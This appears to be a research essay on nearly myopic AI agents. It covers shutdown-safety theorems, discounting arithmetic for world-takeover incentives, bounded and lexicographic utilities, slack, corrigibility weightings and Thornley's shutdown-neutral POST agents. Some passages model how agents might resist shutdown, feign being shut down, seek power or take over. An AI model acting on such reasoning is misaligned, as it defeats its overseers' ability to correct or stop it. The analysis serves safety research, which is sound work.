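In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) keep γ fixed and study small changes to the environment instead, because developers test an AI system in one setting and deploy it in another. They choose a set of "safe" states that the agent can never leave, such as having shut down. An environment counts as safe if every policy within some tolerance η of optimal reaches one of these states in at most N steps on average.

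Suppose an environment is safe in this sense at γ = 0. An agent with a small positive γ never gives up more than γR/(1 − γ) of present reward, so its policy stays within η of the myopic optimum whenever γ is below η/(η + R). It therefore also shuts down in at most N steps on average. This holds even when policies tie, because the definition requires every tied policy to shut down. That requirement is strict, since an environment fails it if shutting down and carrying on give the same immediate reward, even if the myopic agent happens to shut down.

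Their first theorem is that a safe environment stays safe under small enough changes. Two environments are close if each state in one has a counterpart in the other with similar rewards and similar chances of leading to similar states. In a close enough environment, every policy within η/2 of optimal shuts down in at most N + 1 steps on average.

The theorem requires that no other state closely resemble a safe one, and it fails without that condition. In the counterexample, every route to shutdown leads instead to a state where the agent is "playing dead". There it earns almost nothing, but at each step it has a small chance of leaving. If that chance is one in a thousand, the agent looks shut down for about a thousand steps and then returns. This change to the environment can be as small as we like, yet no nearly optimal policy ever shuts down.

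The second theorem covers agents with a fixed policy, such as a language model whose training has finished. Gunter and colleagues define safety here as the probability of ever reaching shutdown, and they prove a bound on how fast it can fall as the inputs and the environment change. The bound applies only to small enough changes.

They warn that a "sufficiently" small change "may be extremely small", in which case neither theorem covers the changes developers care about. They also point out that an agent may resist shutdown for a while and still count as safe. The second theorem's formula shows how weak the guarantee can be. With one safe state and an agent that has about a 1% chance of shutting down at each step, the formula allows the probability of shutdown to fall by up to 10,100 times the size of the change. For a change of size 0.0001, that limit is 1.01, which guarantees nothing because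 no probability can fall by more than 1.

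## Very large future stakes and the reply from bounded concern

The safe range γ < Δ/(Δ + R) shrinks as the largest possible reward R grows. Suppose the smallest present gap Δ is one paperclip and taking over the world would yield 10³⁰ paperclips in a single step. The range then ends at about 10⁻³⁰, and it is hard to see how training could reliably push a weight below that. But the bound allows for a worst case in which the whole reward arrives at the next step. Taking over the world would require more steps, and each one would discount the reward further.

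### How much delay is enough

EulersApprentice, who proposed the one-second half-life on LessWrong, also estimated how much delay would make a takeover not worthwhile. The Earth contains about 6 × 10²⁷ grams of matter. Adding a couple of orders of magnitude for the benefit of being left undisturbed brings the prize to roughly 10³⁰ paperclips, or about 2¹⁰⁰. After 100 half-lives, which here is 100 seconds, that prize is worth about as much as one paperclip today. If the fastest possible takeover takes longer than that, an AI that would have to give up one paperclip to attempt it makes the paperclip instead.

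More generally, suppose a plan costs Δ in present payoff and yields F after a delay T, and let h be the half-life. The plan pays only if F · 2^(−T/h) is greater than Δ, which means

T < h · log₂(F/Δ).

The safe delay therefore grows only with the logarithm of the stakes. Making the stakes a thousand times larger adds about ten half-lives to the delay. A one-in-a-million chance of 10⁸⁰ paperclips, about one for every atom in the observable universe, has an expected value of 10⁷⁴ paperclips. The safe delay is then about 246 half-lives, or four minutes if the half-life is a second.

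The same arithmetic works for a discount factor per step. At γ = 0.01 the half-life is about 0.15 steps, so 15 steps reduce 10³⁰ to 1. If the weight shrinks exponentially with delay, the stakes claim is therefore weak for any physically plausible prize that takes a while to collect.

But the calculation depends on the present loss Δ and on how the weight falls with delay. If the agent gives up only a billionth of a paperclip to attempt the takeover, the safe delay rises by 30 half-lives, and if it gives up nothing, no delay is long enough. Human discounting looks more hyperbolic than exponential, with a weight that falls roughly as 1/(1 + t) after a delay t. If t is in seconds, a prize of 10³⁰ paperclips would still be worth one paperclip after more than 10²² years. If the residual weight is instead a separate long-term goal without discounting, delay does not help. A weight of one in a million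 makes 10³⁰ paperclips count as 10²⁴, whenever they arrive.

### Stranger prizes and growing power

The first of two main replies to the half-life proposal concerned physically implausible prizes. Suppose the AI assigns a one-in-a-million chance to being able to use a galaxy's worth of resources to send 10³⁰ paperclips back in time. Those paperclips would arrive before the plan began, so the half-life would not discount them. Or suppose it assigns the same chance to creating a parallel universe with 3^^^3 paperclips, a number equal to a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on) with about 7.6 trillion threes. Taking the logarithm removes roughly one level of the tower, so the safe delay is still unimaginably long.

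The commenter who raised this suggested hard-coding the AI to believe that time travel and such vast universes are impossible. That would work for the cases the designers think of, but an AI that reasons well about physics might think of others. The reply also assumes that the AI's probabilities do not fall as fast as the prizes grow. If it gave a prize of N paperclips a probability well below 1/N, the enormous prizes would add little expected value. Nothing guarantees that a trained system assigns probabilities this way.

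The second reply was that power can grow faster than the discount shrinks it. Let an agent with power q make paperclips at rate q, and let its discount rate be δ, which is about 0.693/h. If its power never changes, the discounted total of all its paperclips is q/δ. Now suppose it can make its power grow at rate g, but only by giving up a share c of its output. As long as g is below δ, the total becomes

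(1 − c)q/(δ − g).

This is larger than q/δ exactly when

g > cδ.

Growing is worthwhile for the agent if its power doubles in less than h/c. If growing uses 1% of output (c = 0.01) and the half-life h is one hour, the agent will seek power if it can double its power in less than 100 hours.

The safest case is when power can gain only one thing at a time, so the agent has to stop making paperclips to grow. Then c = 1, and growth is worthwhile only if power doubles in less than the half-life, which is a demanding condition when the half-life is one second. But if the agent can grow without giving up any paperclips, c = 0 and any growth is worthwhile, however steep the discount.

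Setting the weight to exactly zero would not necessarily help in that last case. If the quickest way to make paperclips in the next few minutes is to seize more machines, an exactly myopic agent seizes them too, and then starts the following few minutes with more power. The commenter warned that a sequence of such short plans could still end up dangerous. This problem comes from short-term goals themselves, so it counts against exact myopia about as much as against a small residual weight.

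### Putting a cap on the future

Bounded concern is a more direct answer to large stakes. The agent still gives the future a weight ε, but its future value stops counting beyond some limit B:

S(a) = P(a) + ε · min(F(a), B).

If F is never negative, the future can add at most εB to any action's score, so the agent makes the best present choice whenever εB is smaller than Δ. This is the same threshold as in the single decision, ε < Δ/B, except that B is now set by the agent's goal rather than by how much future value is available in the world.

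Suppose the stamp collector has ε = 0.0001 and a cap of 1,000 future stamps, so the future can add at most 0.1 to a score. One dealer sells 40 stamps today. Another sells 39 and credibly promises 10³⁰ more next year. Without the cap, the second offer scores about 10²⁶, and the collector takes it. With the cap, it scores 39.1, so the collector buys the 40 stamps. The cap also limits the effect of 3^^^3 stamps in a parallel universe, since a one-in-a-million chance of them adds at most a ten-millionth to the score.

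Now suppose that both dealers sell 40 stamps today but deliveries sometimes fail. The first dealer delivers 99.9% of the time and the second 99.8%, so the expected numbers are 39.96 and 39.92, a gap of 0.04. If the second dealer makes the same promise about next year, the promise adds 0.1, which raises its offer to 40.02, and the collector takes it. A promise of anything over 400 future stamps would be enough. Moderate future stakes can therefore still decide every near tie, even though the cap stops enormous stakes from mattering more than moderate ones.

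The cap also has to apply to the future as a whole. If each later episode has its own cap of 1,000 stamps and all episodes count equally, a million episodes can add up to a billion stamps. εB is then 100,000 instead of 0.1.

A harder problem is explaining where the cap would come from. The objection to exact myopia concerns a weight on the future that training leaves by accident, and a designer who could cap an accidental goal could presumably also delete it. Bounded concern therefore helps only if accidental goals tend to be bounded anyway, or if designers deliberately train in a bounded long-term goal and it displaces unbounded ones.

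Reinforcement learning gives one reason to expect some bounded goals. Many methods limit how far a single update can change the probability of an action, usually to about 20%, so beyond a certain point a higher return does not strengthen the behaviour any further. Redwood Research suggests that a model trained this way may care about its return only up to a point, as if it maximised a function that levels off.

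This is a conjecture, and even if it is right, the bound may not cover the model's concern for the future. Clipping acts on the returns that training measures. If the residual weight is a discount factor inside those returns, the bound covers the future as well. But if it is a separate goal about the world after training, the returns never included it, and clipping would not bound it. The model would then have a bounded present goal and an unbounded future one, which is probably worse than no bound at all, because a present goal that levels off produces more near ties for the future goal to break.

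### Ten paperclips, and making sure of them

The LessWrong thread also includes a proposal for a utility function that stops rising at ten paperclips. The cap applies to present and future paperclips combined. Once the AI is certain of having ten, even a universe full of paperclips would add no utility, so it has no reason to take over the world to make more.

The AI may still have a reason to protect the paperclips it has. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a thief will take all ten, which makes their expected worth 9.99. Guards and cameras could cut the risk to one in a million and raise the expected worth to 9.99999. The gain is only about 0.01, but more paperclips add nothing, so this is the best thing left for the AI to do. After that, it can work on the remaining one-in-a-million risk. A capped goal therefore limits how much the AI can gain but doesn't give it a point at which to stop.

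As before, an agent with residual weight ε on a future capped at B values certainty about that future at no more than εB. It will not secure that certainty if doing so means giving up more than εB of present payoff. But when the present task is finished and nothing else competes, the agent may put all its spare effort into insurance.

The commenter who suggested ten paperclips wanted to combine the cap with a short time horizon, a penalty on side effects and mild optimisation, which means not pushing the goal as far as it will go. The penalty works well with the cap because, after making its ten paperclips, the AI can gain at most another 0.01, so a penalty of 0.02 for building a fortress is enough to deter it. No fixed penalty is reliably enough for an uncapped goal, because a larger gain might always be possible.

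A cap can also make an agent more willing to gamble. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that bounded utility restrains an agent when a prize is very unlikely, but not necessarily when the prize is already fairly likely and the agent can make it slightly more so. Suppose a prize is worth 1,000, which is also the cap, and the agent has a 49.9% chance of winning it. The agent can either raise the chance to 50.1% or take a sure gain of x, which it keeps whether or not it wins. An agent with no cap raises the chance if x is below 2. A capped agent gets no benefit from x if it also wins the prize, so x counts only about half the time, and the agent raises the chance if x is below about 4.

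Tarsney argues that most real choices about high stakes are of this kind. A voter's preferred candidate, for instance, might win without their vote. An AI with a long-term goal might similarly think that the goal already has a fair chance of being achieved and that its actions can only change that chance.

This effect depends on putting the sure gain and the prize under the same cap. If the cap excludes the present payoff, as in the formula for S(a), today's gain keeps its full value whatever happens later, and the shift of 0.2 percentage points is worth only 2ε. For a nearly myopic agent, it is therefore better to cap only the future payoff. But this removes the protection that the ten-paperclip limit offered against an agent that wants unlimited paperclips now.

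### What a cap costs

Philosophers have studied the same choice between bounded and unbounded goals in ethics. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone with one guaranteed year of happy life left. The devil offers to replace it with ten years at probability 0.999, then 100 years at probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance of getting them by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of living 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and will almost certainly die that night.

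An agent can respond recklessly, accepting every trade and so giving up a sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize. It can respond timidly, refusing some trade however much the devil adds to the prize. Or it can deny that preferences are transitive, so that each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first. An agent that maximises expected value is timid if value has an upper limit and reckless if it doesn't.

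Suppose, for example, that x extra years have a value of x/(x + 1,000), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. The agent then accepts six trades and stops with a 99.4% chance of a million years. Ten million years would be worth slightly more, but not enough to make up for another 0.1% risk.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that refusing such trades is harder to defend than it looks. A gamble with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives seems clearly worse than one with the same chance of success that saves 10,000 lives in 99% of successes and 999 in the other 1%. Repeating this change a thousand times, with ten times as many lives in the good case and one fewer in the bad case each time, leads to a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of lives and no lives saved otherwise. A timid view can hold that this final gamble is no better than the first, but it then has to reject either the claim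 that every step is an improvement or transitivity.

They also describe a coin toss that brings a very long happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If a happy life of 10¹⁰ years is already close to the upper limit of value, a bounded view implies that it would be wrong to lengthen that life to 10⁸⁰ years if doing so added one more second of misery on tails. This is extreme caution, even though no tiny probabilities are involved.

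These are serious objections to a theory of what is good. They count for much less against a cap on a nearly myopic agent, because its designers want it to refuse the devil's trades and pass up vast later gains for the sake of small present ones.

One drawback of bounded value still applies here, because it makes the agent's behaviour harder to predict. If value has an upper limit, how much a new gain counts depends on how much value already exists. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* builds on an old objection in population ethics, that our decisions today should not depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt. An agent that values the total number of stamps in the universe, up to a limit, will care a lot about making more if it believes the universe has almost none, and very little if it believes distant galaxies are full of them. Its designers would have to know what it believes about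 those galaxies to predict how strongly the future influences it. That influence still cannot exceed εB, so they can plan for the worst case, but only if they know ε and B.

Beckstead and Thomas give a related example of how a bounded view can favour acting on unlikely possibilities. In a utopia whose records show a long and happy history, historians cannot quite rule out that the records are fake and the past was terrible. If the records are true, the world is already close to the upper limit of value, and further benefits add almost nothing. The view may then favour a policy that helps a few people only if the records are fake over one that helps everybody if they are true. A capped agent could similarly concentrate on unlikely scenarios in which its goal has failed, because those are the only ones in which it can still make much difference.

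Wilkinson also shows that uncertainty about distant events can make a bounded agent take a long shot it would otherwise refuse. Suppose an agent must choose between a sure gain of 1 and a one-in-a-billion chance of something enormous, and is also uncertain about the value of events that neither option affects. If that uncertainty is wide enough, about a billion times the sure gain, and extreme values are likely enough, the long shot gives at least as high a chance as the sure gain of reaching any given level of total value. This is because the sure gain adds only 1 to every possible total, which hardly changes the chance of reaching any level. An agent that always prefers more value to less must then take the long shot, even if its utility is bounded.

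That argument assumes that the sure gain and the long shot add to the same total. It does not apply to a nearly myopic agent that caps only the value of the future and counts the present separately, and neither does Tarsney's point about likely prizes. Wilkinson later defended this line of argument against objections from Russell and Goodsell in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. The dispute is about which gambles are morally better, so it does not settle which agents people should build.

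Ignoring tiny probabilities is an alternative to capping value. Beckstead and Thomas show that the simplest version fails, because every outcome becomes improbable when described in enough detail. They repair it by ignoring the most extreme outcomes on each side of a gamble, except to break ties. But if the agent ignores everything below one in 100,000, a slightly higher chance of a large enough prize can still outweigh any sure thing. For an agent with a residual weight on the future, the repaired rule removes the parallel universes but leaves every large prize that the agent considers reasonably likely.

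### What no cap costs

Leaving value unbounded causes problems even without a hostile devil. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible payoff adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite although every payoff is finite. An agent with unbounded utility would therefore rate the gamble above each of its possible outcomes, and would swap any result, once it knew it, for a fresh ticket. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless view must either accept something like this or give up the even more basic principle that an option which turns out at least as well in every case is at least as good.

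Infinite payoffs make the problem worse, because if a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize beats any sure thing, the same chance of an infinite prize does too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible but still spend nearly all their resources looking for it instead of building a utopia. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, says it would be suspiciously convenient if the chances of infinite value cancelled out exactly between our options in every case. Unless they do, an unbounded agent has to keep looking for tiny differences in those chances.

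The stakes claim is strongest when the prize is infinite. Any positive ε multiplied by an infinite prize is infinite, so no weight above zero is small enough to make a nearly myopic agent disregard it. Discounting removes some of these cases because it keeps the value of an endless stream of reward finite, but it doesn't apply to a separate long-term goal with a constant weight.

Beckstead and Thomas also have a result about moral uncertainty that comes close to a general proof of the stakes claim. Suppose a person is unsure which of several theories of value is true, ranks gambles by expected utility, and prefers one option to another whenever the first is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. If each theory also ranks gambles by expected utility, a theorem of John Harsanyi implies that the person's utility is a weighted sum of the theories' utilities, with a positive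 weight on each. If even one theory's utility is unbounded and the others do not cancel it out, the sum is unbounded and the person must be reckless.

If we replace "theory" with "goal", the person becomes an agent with a bounded short-term goal and a small weight on an unbounded long-term one. Neither bounding the short-term goal nor shrinking the weight prevents recklessness. The agent can avoid it only if the long-term goal is bounded, its weight is exactly zero, or the goals are combined in some way other than a weighted sum. Beckstead and Thomas mention one such way, a view called My Favourite Theory, on which a person follows the theory they find most likely. Similarly, an agent that acted only on the goal with the most weight would ignore a small residual weight on the future.

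How much this matters for real systems depends on whether they pursue their goals as consistently as the theorem assumes. A trained model that puts a small weight on the long term may never multiply that weight by the universe-sized stakes involved. The theorem shows what follows if it does, and more capable systems may come closer to doing so.

Later work has looked for a position between the two extremes. Tarsney proves that no view can avoid reckless-looking choices in every setting, including those with small shifts in middling probabilities, while also keeping three plausible principles: preferences never run in a circle, a very weak dominance rule holds, and for any outcome, a better one and a worse one are possible. A hard cap like the ten-paperclip limit violates the third principle, since no outcome is better than ten paperclips. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*,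 concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most sweeping versions of each side. If so, a cap on an agent's concern for the future is not a mistake that better reasoning would have to correct. The earlier paper recommends a different middle position, in which an agent has no preference between some sure gains and some long shots.

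## Ranking the present strictly first, or leaving some options unranked

An agent that does not rank some sure gains against some long shots violates one axiom of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent that ranks every present gain above every future one violates another. Both agents can ignore enormous future stakes, but they behave very differently when options tie.

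### Continuity and completeness

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent maximises the expected value of some numerical utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions. The conditions concern lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, set them out as follows:

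- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

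A stamp collector who ranks the present strictly first violates continuity. Let p be 41 stamps today, q be 40 stamps today and 1,000 next year, and r be 40 stamps today and nothing later. The collector prefers p to q and q to r. A mixture that yields p with probability α and r otherwise gives an average of 40 + α stamps today. If α is above zero, the collector prefers the mixture to q, even when α is one in a billion. If α is zero, the mixture is r, which is worse than q, so no value of α makes the mixture and q equally good.

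The mathematician Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent that meets the other three conditions still maximises a utility, but the utility is a list of numbers. The agent compares two lists by their first entries and moves to the next entry only if those are equal. The collector's list is (P, F), where P stands for stamps today and F for later stamps.

Hausner's theorem also shows which changes to the list preserve the ranking. We can add any multiple of P to F, because F matters only when the values of P are equal. But a collector with the list (P + εF, F) has different preferences from one with the list (P, F) for any nonzero ε, however small. So a strict ranking is, at least in theory, as sensitive to a tiny weight on the future as exact myopia is.

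### Why one number cannot do the job

For a finite set of sure outcomes, a single numerical score can represent the strict ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the general result that any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options can be represented this way. If stamps come in whole numbers and the future can bring at most 1,000 of them, the score P + 0.0005F ranks sure outcomes exactly as the strict collector does, because future stamps add at most 0.5 to the score, less than one present stamp adds.

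The score stops matching the strict collector's choices when outcomes are uncertain. A 1% chance of an extra stamp today adds 0.01 to the score, while 1,000 certain stamps next year add 0.5, so next year's stamps score higher even though the strict collector would take the 1% chance. A smaller weight on future stamps would still produce this mismatch, but at a smaller probability.

If the present payoff can be any real number, no numerical score can represent the strict ranking, even when outcomes are certain. If such a score existed, then for each present payoff x, "x now and one stamp later" would score higher than "x now and nothing later", leaving an interval between the two scores. The intervals for different values of x could not overlap, because every option with more now outranks every option with less. Each interval would contain at least one fraction, so every real number x would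 have a fraction of its own, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

### The button again

With a strict ranking, pressing the button from *Open Problems with Myopia* is worth (1, −10) and refraining is worth (0, 0), so the agent presses. It would still press if the later loss were 10³⁰ and the present gain were a billionth. The stakes claim fails for this agent even when the prize is infinite, because the agent never multiplies a small weight by a large prize. Unlike with bounded concern, its designers do not need to know the smallest present gap or the largest possible stakes.

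If the reward for pressing is cut to zero, pressing is worth (0, −10) and refraining is worth (0, 0), so the agent refrains. It would refrain even if the later loss were only a billionth, and so would every agent with a positive weight on the future. As with the two stamp dealers, weighted agents approach the strict ranking as ε shrinks to zero, whereas an exactly myopic agent is indifferent when present rewards tie.

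A designer who chooses a strict ranking therefore accepts the tie claim in full. Such an agent always completes a harmful plan if none of the steps makes the present worse.

Most work on lexical ordering does not face this problem, because it puts safety first and ordinary performance second. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with a planner looking for a path past an unsafe region. A planner that adds a penalty for risk to the length of the path may cut through the corner of the region, because the shorter route makes up for the penalty. A planner that ranks risk first goes around the region and uses length only to choose among the safest paths. Breaking ties by length is acceptable there, but an agent that ranks the present first breaks ties by its concern for the future, which its designers wanted to remove.

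### A strict ranking over time

A ranking for a single decision does not settle what an agent wants over a sequence of them. Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom they call Memorylessness. If the same event comes first in two sequences, it must either leave the agent's preference between the rest unchanged or make the agent indifferent to everything that follows. With completeness, transitivity and independence, this gives a utility of the form

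u(e, then τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ),

where e is the first event, τ is the rest of the sequence, r(e) is a list of rewards, and Γ(e) is a matrix that does the work of a discount factor. The matrix may be zero, in which case nothing afterwards matters. An exactly myopic agent is the case in which Γ is zero for every event.

An agent that ranks plans by today's stamps, and uses the total from all later days only to break ties, violates Memorylessness. Suppose plan A brings two stamps on Tuesday and none on Wednesday, while plan B brings one on Tuesday and five on Wednesday. On Monday, when neither plan yields anything, the agent prefers B because it brings six stamps later and A brings two. On Tuesday it prefers A, because two stamps today outrank one, even though it has learned nothing new. The agent that appears just above γ = 0, which ranks each day above all later ones, prefers A on both days.

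Where the axioms do hold, giving up continuity has few drawbacks. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, if every reward in the list is discounted, a finite process with lexical rewards has a single policy that is best from every starting state and never needs to randomise. Ordinary decision processes have the same property. If a designer instead maximises one reward subject to a limit on another, the best policy may have to randomise or depend on where the agent starts.

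### Noise

Real agents estimate payoffs with some error. Suppose two dealers both offer 40 stamps today, but the collector estimates 40.0003 from the first and 39.9998 from the second. If it ranks the present strictly first, it chooses the first dealer regardless of next year's payoffs. If the errors can take any value in a continuous range, exact ties have probability zero, so the collector never considers the future and behaves like an exactly myopic agent that lets noise break its ties.

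An agent can never establish by sampling alone that two actions tie, however much data it collects. *When More Objectives Make Identification Easier* (2026) examines how many samples a learner needs to find the better of two options under a lexical order. In its basic setting, the number is proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap on the first objective, so a gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples. The number grows without limit as the gap approaches zero.

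This helps anyone who wants a myopic agent, because a leftover goal ranked second never affects the agent's choice. But the protection requires fine-grained errors that differ between the two actions, so it fails where pass-or-fail grading or rounding produces exact ties.

Researchers who build lexical learners want the second goal to matter, so they treat the effect of noise as a problem to fix. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, keep a separate value estimate for each reward. In every state, their agent keeps the actions whose value on the first reward is within a tolerance of the best, then chooses among them by the second. They prove that one family of their algorithms converges to the lexically best policy if, among other conditions, the tolerance is positive but smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two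 actions. They concede that designers generally cannot know this gap in advance. Read literally, the condition excludes exact ties, where the gap is zero, but those are the only cases in which the second reward matters, so it presumably refers to the smallest gap above zero. They also mention that storing the values at low precision would serve as a tolerance, so a designer could introduce one by accident.

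In experiments by Skalse and colleagues, one agent neglected its second goal, while in another task agents made progress only on the second. The first task was a grid world with unsafe squares, where safety came first and reaching a goal quickly came second. One agent was the safest of all those tested but earned no reward. The other was a driving task, where the first goal was to avoid collisions at a busy intersection and the second was to reach the destination. Every algorithm did about as badly on collisions as a random driver, yet still increased its reward for arriving. Skalse and colleagues count this as failing gracefully. In an agent that ranks the present first, it would be a cause for concern, because the agent could act on a long-term goal whenever it cannot make progress on its present task.

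### Slack brings the trade-offs back

A tolerance wide enough to handle noise also lets the agent give up some present payoff for future payoff. An agent that may give up 0.01 per decision can give up 10 over 1,000 decisions. Skalse and colleagues prove that with tolerance t and discount factor γ on the first reward, the total loss on that reward is at most t/(1 − γ) in the long run. For t = 0.01 and γ = 0.999, this bound is also 10.

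Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, work in the other direction, from total loss to loss per step. They call the permitted loss slack, and they show that allowing (1 − γ)δ at each step is enough to keep the total loss below δ. At γ = 0.999, a total of 0.01 leaves only 0.00001 per step. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, observe that slack small enough to carry a guarantee is generally too tight to express what users want. Designers can allow more slack and may still get useful behaviour, but they lose the guarantee.

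Wray and colleagues introduced slack because they found a strict order too rigid. Their example is a car that can drive itself on some roads. If the driver is tired, the car should strictly favour those roads, with no slack. If the driver is alert, it should favour the fastest route, perhaps with some slack to include more self-driving stretches. More recently, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) includes a selection rule with slack, which keeps every action within a margin of the best on one score before it turns to the next.

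For a nearly myopic agent, slack works somewhat like a cap on the future's influence. With slack of 0.01, the agent won't give up more than 0.01 of present value in a single decision, however large the future gain. But slack also makes the agent more sensitive to trivial future gains. It will give up 0.009 now for a future gain of a billionth, while an agent with a plain weight of 0.001 would require at least nine units of future value.

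Slack can also make preferences cyclic. Suppose the options are A = (1.000, 0), B = (0.992, 5) and C = (0.984, 10), where the first number is the present payoff and the second is the future payoff, and the slack is 0.01. The agent chooses B over A because the present loss is within the slack and the future is better. It chooses C over B for the same reason, but it chooses A over C because a present loss of 0.016 exceeds the slack. An agent that considers one swap at a time can therefore move from A to C, and over a long enough chain of such swaps it can lose any amount of present payoff. Measuring the slack from the best option available at the start, rather than from the agent's current option, prevents this.

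A fixed threshold also avoids the circle. In Tercan and Prabhu's example of a journey, slack means accepting any trip at most 20% slower than the fastest, while a threshold means accepting any trip that takes at most 30 minutes. The agent treats all payoffs above the threshold as equal, so its ranking stays transitive. But it breaks those ties by future payoffs, so if it easily meets its present goal, future payoffs determine nearly everything it does.

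These effects arise when a rule uses future consequences to settle near ties. The fixed-default rule for single decisions also has a tolerance, but it avoids these effects because it settles near ties with a list of safe actions.

### Large gaps between weights

A designer can imitate a strict order with an ordinary weighted sum if the lower goals are bounded. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does this for agents that should accept correction and shutdown. The agent has five separate scores, for deferring to a human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but the agent maximises a single sum

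α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅,

with weights far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for a violation higher up. The condition on the last two weights is

α₅/α₄ < |c|/(2B),

where the task score lies between −B and B, and |c| is in effect the smallest irreversible effect that the design has to prevent. This is the threshold ε < Δ/B again. The proposal is a form of bounded concern, and continuity holds.

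The weights need not be far apart. With B = 1 and |c| = 1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy all of Nayebi's conditions for a single round. But if the design has to prevent effects as small as 0.01, α₄ must be more than 200 times α₅. *LPPG-RL* (2025), which presents a lexical training method, warns that extreme weights set by hand do not guarantee that the higher-priority goals are preserved. Its method instead looks for training updates compatible with all of those goals. Nayebi does obtain a guarantee from weights, but only by bounding every score.

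An advantage of the weighted sum is that small errors do limited damage. Nayebi proves that the probability of a violation in one round is at most the total error times a constant that depends on the margins between the weights. For the weights above, the constant is about 2.3. If the agent's planning falls short of the best by 0.01 and its learned utility is off by at most 0.01, the total error in the formula is 0.05, so the probability is at most about 12%.

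The guarantee for many rounds is much narrower. An agent might violate a safety condition today in order to score better on the same conditions later, so Nayebi requires each margin to exceed everything that later rounds could add. That amount is

2γM/(1 − γ),

where M is the largest total score possible in one round. But the conditions on the weights force M to be more than five times the smallest margin. The requirement can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/11, and for the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 it holds only below 1/41. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps as γ approaches 1. That cannot satisfy this requirement, because larger weights raise M as well. The many-round theorem covers only agents that already discount the future steeply.

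Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that obeying a human's instruction to shut down must be worth infinitely more than the system's task, because no amount of success at the task should make evasion permissible. Scales of value that allow such infinite differences are called non-Archimedean, and they build theirs from a lexical order that puts the shutdown instruction first.

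### Options the agent does not rank

Benavoli and colleagues also want to give up completeness. Developers often train language models on the choices of human raters who must pick one of two answers. A rater who cannot compare the answers may choose differently on different days. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a rater will appear irrational under a system that assumes complete preferences.

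Some options may be hard to compare, such as two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The encyclopedia adds that completeness holds automatically if preference just means choice, since a person who must choose will choose something. *The Shutdown Problem* avoids this by defining a lack of preference in terms of repeated choices, so that an agent lacks a preference between two options if it would sometimes choose each.

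Adding a small improvement, or sweetener, to one of two options shows whether an agent is indifferent between them or has left them unranked. Suppose someone has no preference between a week in the mountains and a week by the sea. If they are indifferent, adding a free breakfast at the seaside hotel will make them prefer the seaside. If the options are unranked, they may still have no preference between the mountains and the seaside, even though they prefer the seaside with breakfast to the seaside without it. Scoring each option with a single number cannot represent this pattern, because the mountains would need the same score as both seaside holidays, which must have different scores.

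A small residual weight on the future acts as a small sweetener for whichever option has the better future. This is always enough to make an agent prefer that option if it was otherwise indifferent, but it may not be enough if the agent had left the two options unranked.

### Agents that are neutral about shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has used unranked options to design agents that do not resist shutdown. As Benavoli and colleagues recount, Thornley showed that an agent with complete preferences, if it is discriminating enough to be useful, will often prefer that its shutdown button be pressed or that it stay unpressed, and will act on that preference. An exactly indifferent agent would have no such preference, but the slightest change in what it stands to gain would give it one, just as any increase in γ above 0 ends a myopic agent's indifference to the future.

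Thornley's alternative is the POST agent ("preferences only between same-length trajectories"). A trajectory is a possible life of the agent up to shutdown. The agent ranks many pairs of lives of equal length, such as two three-day lives with different numbers of stamps. It leaves every pair of different lengths unranked, however much either life is improved.

In practice, an agent's actions make different lengths of life more or less likely. For these cases, Thornley adds the principle that an agent with no preference between some outcomes should not give anything up to make one of them more likely than another. Together with the POST condition, this implies that the agent should choose one action over another if it is at least as good given each possible length of life and better given some length, whatever the probabilities of the lengths.

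Suppose a collector can allow shutdown or spend one stamp on resisting it:

| | Stamps if shut down after day 1 | Stamps if shut down after day 2 | Chance of reaching day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 10 | 20 | 10% |
| Resist | 9 | 19 | 90% |

Allowing shutdown yields 11 stamps on average and resisting yields 18, so an agent that maximises expected stamps resists. A POST agent allows shutdown, because allowing it yields one more stamp than resisting at either trajectory length.

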